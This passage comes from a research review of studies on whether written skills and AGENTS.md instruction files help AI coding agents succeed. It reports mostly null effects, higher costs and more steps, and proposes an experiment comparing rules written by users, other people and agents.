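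The agents succeeded 68.3% of the time without a skill and 67.5% of the time with the full skill. Versions without the worked examples, the reference notes or both scored between 67.3% and 68.5%, and no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was at least 0.396). An equally long skill about setting up office supplies scored 66.9%, which is not reliably different from the result with the relevant skill.

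In one failure, the task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown", but the skill's notes recommended copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. The model followed the notes and failed. This overgeneralization was avoidable, since the correct instruction was in the same prompt. An added instruction to put the task first raised the overall rate to 68.7%, but that gain over the whole skill could be chance, and the instruction hardly helped with data cleaning.

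The null result is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of runs. Of the 56 tasks, 39 were either very easy or very hard for the models, so a skill could make little difference on them. The study could have missed an effect of one to three points. It used older models that answered in a single response and couldn't run code or check their work. It also didn't test a human-written skill for comparison, and even a good one might have made no difference on these tasks.

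### Instructions that change the work but not the result

Developers' standing instruction files allow a comparison closer to everyday use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent worked without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file it had generated using the command its maker recommends. The study also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, in projects that had no developer-written files.

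| Comparison | Change in success rate (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file against none, SWE-bench | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Generated file against none, 12 projects | −2.0 | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none, 12 projects | +2.4 | 0.21 |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 points on average (p = 0.038), but this was one of four tests, so it is modest evidence that people wrote better files. Gloaguen and colleagues checked that the developers' files differed clearly from generated ones, but some developers may have edited a model's draft.

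With a file, the agents generally followed its instructions, explored more of the code and ran more tests, but an agent can do all this without succeeding more often. On the 12 projects, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 40.7 steps without a file, 45.3 with the developers' file and 46.5 with a generated one. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average.

Zhong and colleagues also found that an agent can use more of the skills it is given without succeeding more often. They compared four methods of producing skills, one of which used Anthropic's guide to writing them. The agent used 84% of the skills from that method, the highest share of the four, but its success rate of 27.3% was no better than with the other methods.

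An instruction can be useful even if it doesn't raise the success rate. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, success meant that the agent's code passed its tests, which rarely check whether code follows a project's conventions. A test of the arithmetic in a quarterly report, for example, would pass whether the figures were in dollars or euros. Many corrections are about requirements like this. When Zhou and colleagues measured violations of users' preferences directly, written rules reduced them substantially while task scores barely moved. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend instruction files for conventions that an agent couldn't guess, and advise developers to leave out generated overviews of the code.

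### The same corrections, written up by people and by agents

In all these studies, the people and the agents started from different information. The authors of curated skills knew the subject and often the task, while the agents had a task description, one attempt or a set of hints. A fair comparison would start from the same real corrections and have three authors turn each one into a rule:

- the user who made the correction, who knows what it was for
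- another person, who sees only the record of the episode
- an agent, which sees the same record

None of the rule writers would see the test tasks. Several people would each write a rule from every correction, since some people write better rules than others. The program would put every rule directly into the agent's context, so that unread rules couldn't distort the result as they may have in SkillsBench. The same agent would then attempt the same held-out tasks with each rule, with the raw episode, and with no memory. Some tasks would fall inside the rule's intended scope and others outside it. Each attempt would be scored on whether the agent followed the user's wishes and whether it did the task well.

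Comparing the second author's rules with the user's and the agent's separates skill in writing rules from knowledge. In the euro example, the user might write "clients in euro countries, but not US tax filings" because they have prepared such filings before. A colleague who has read only the exchange about the French report might write "French clients", as an agent might. If the colleague's rules worked no better than the agent's, the missing information would be something only the user knows, and the agent should ask for it before storing anything. If the colleague's rules worked as well as the user's and clearly better than the agent's, the agent would be failing to use information already in the record, and training it to write better rules would be the more promising remedy.
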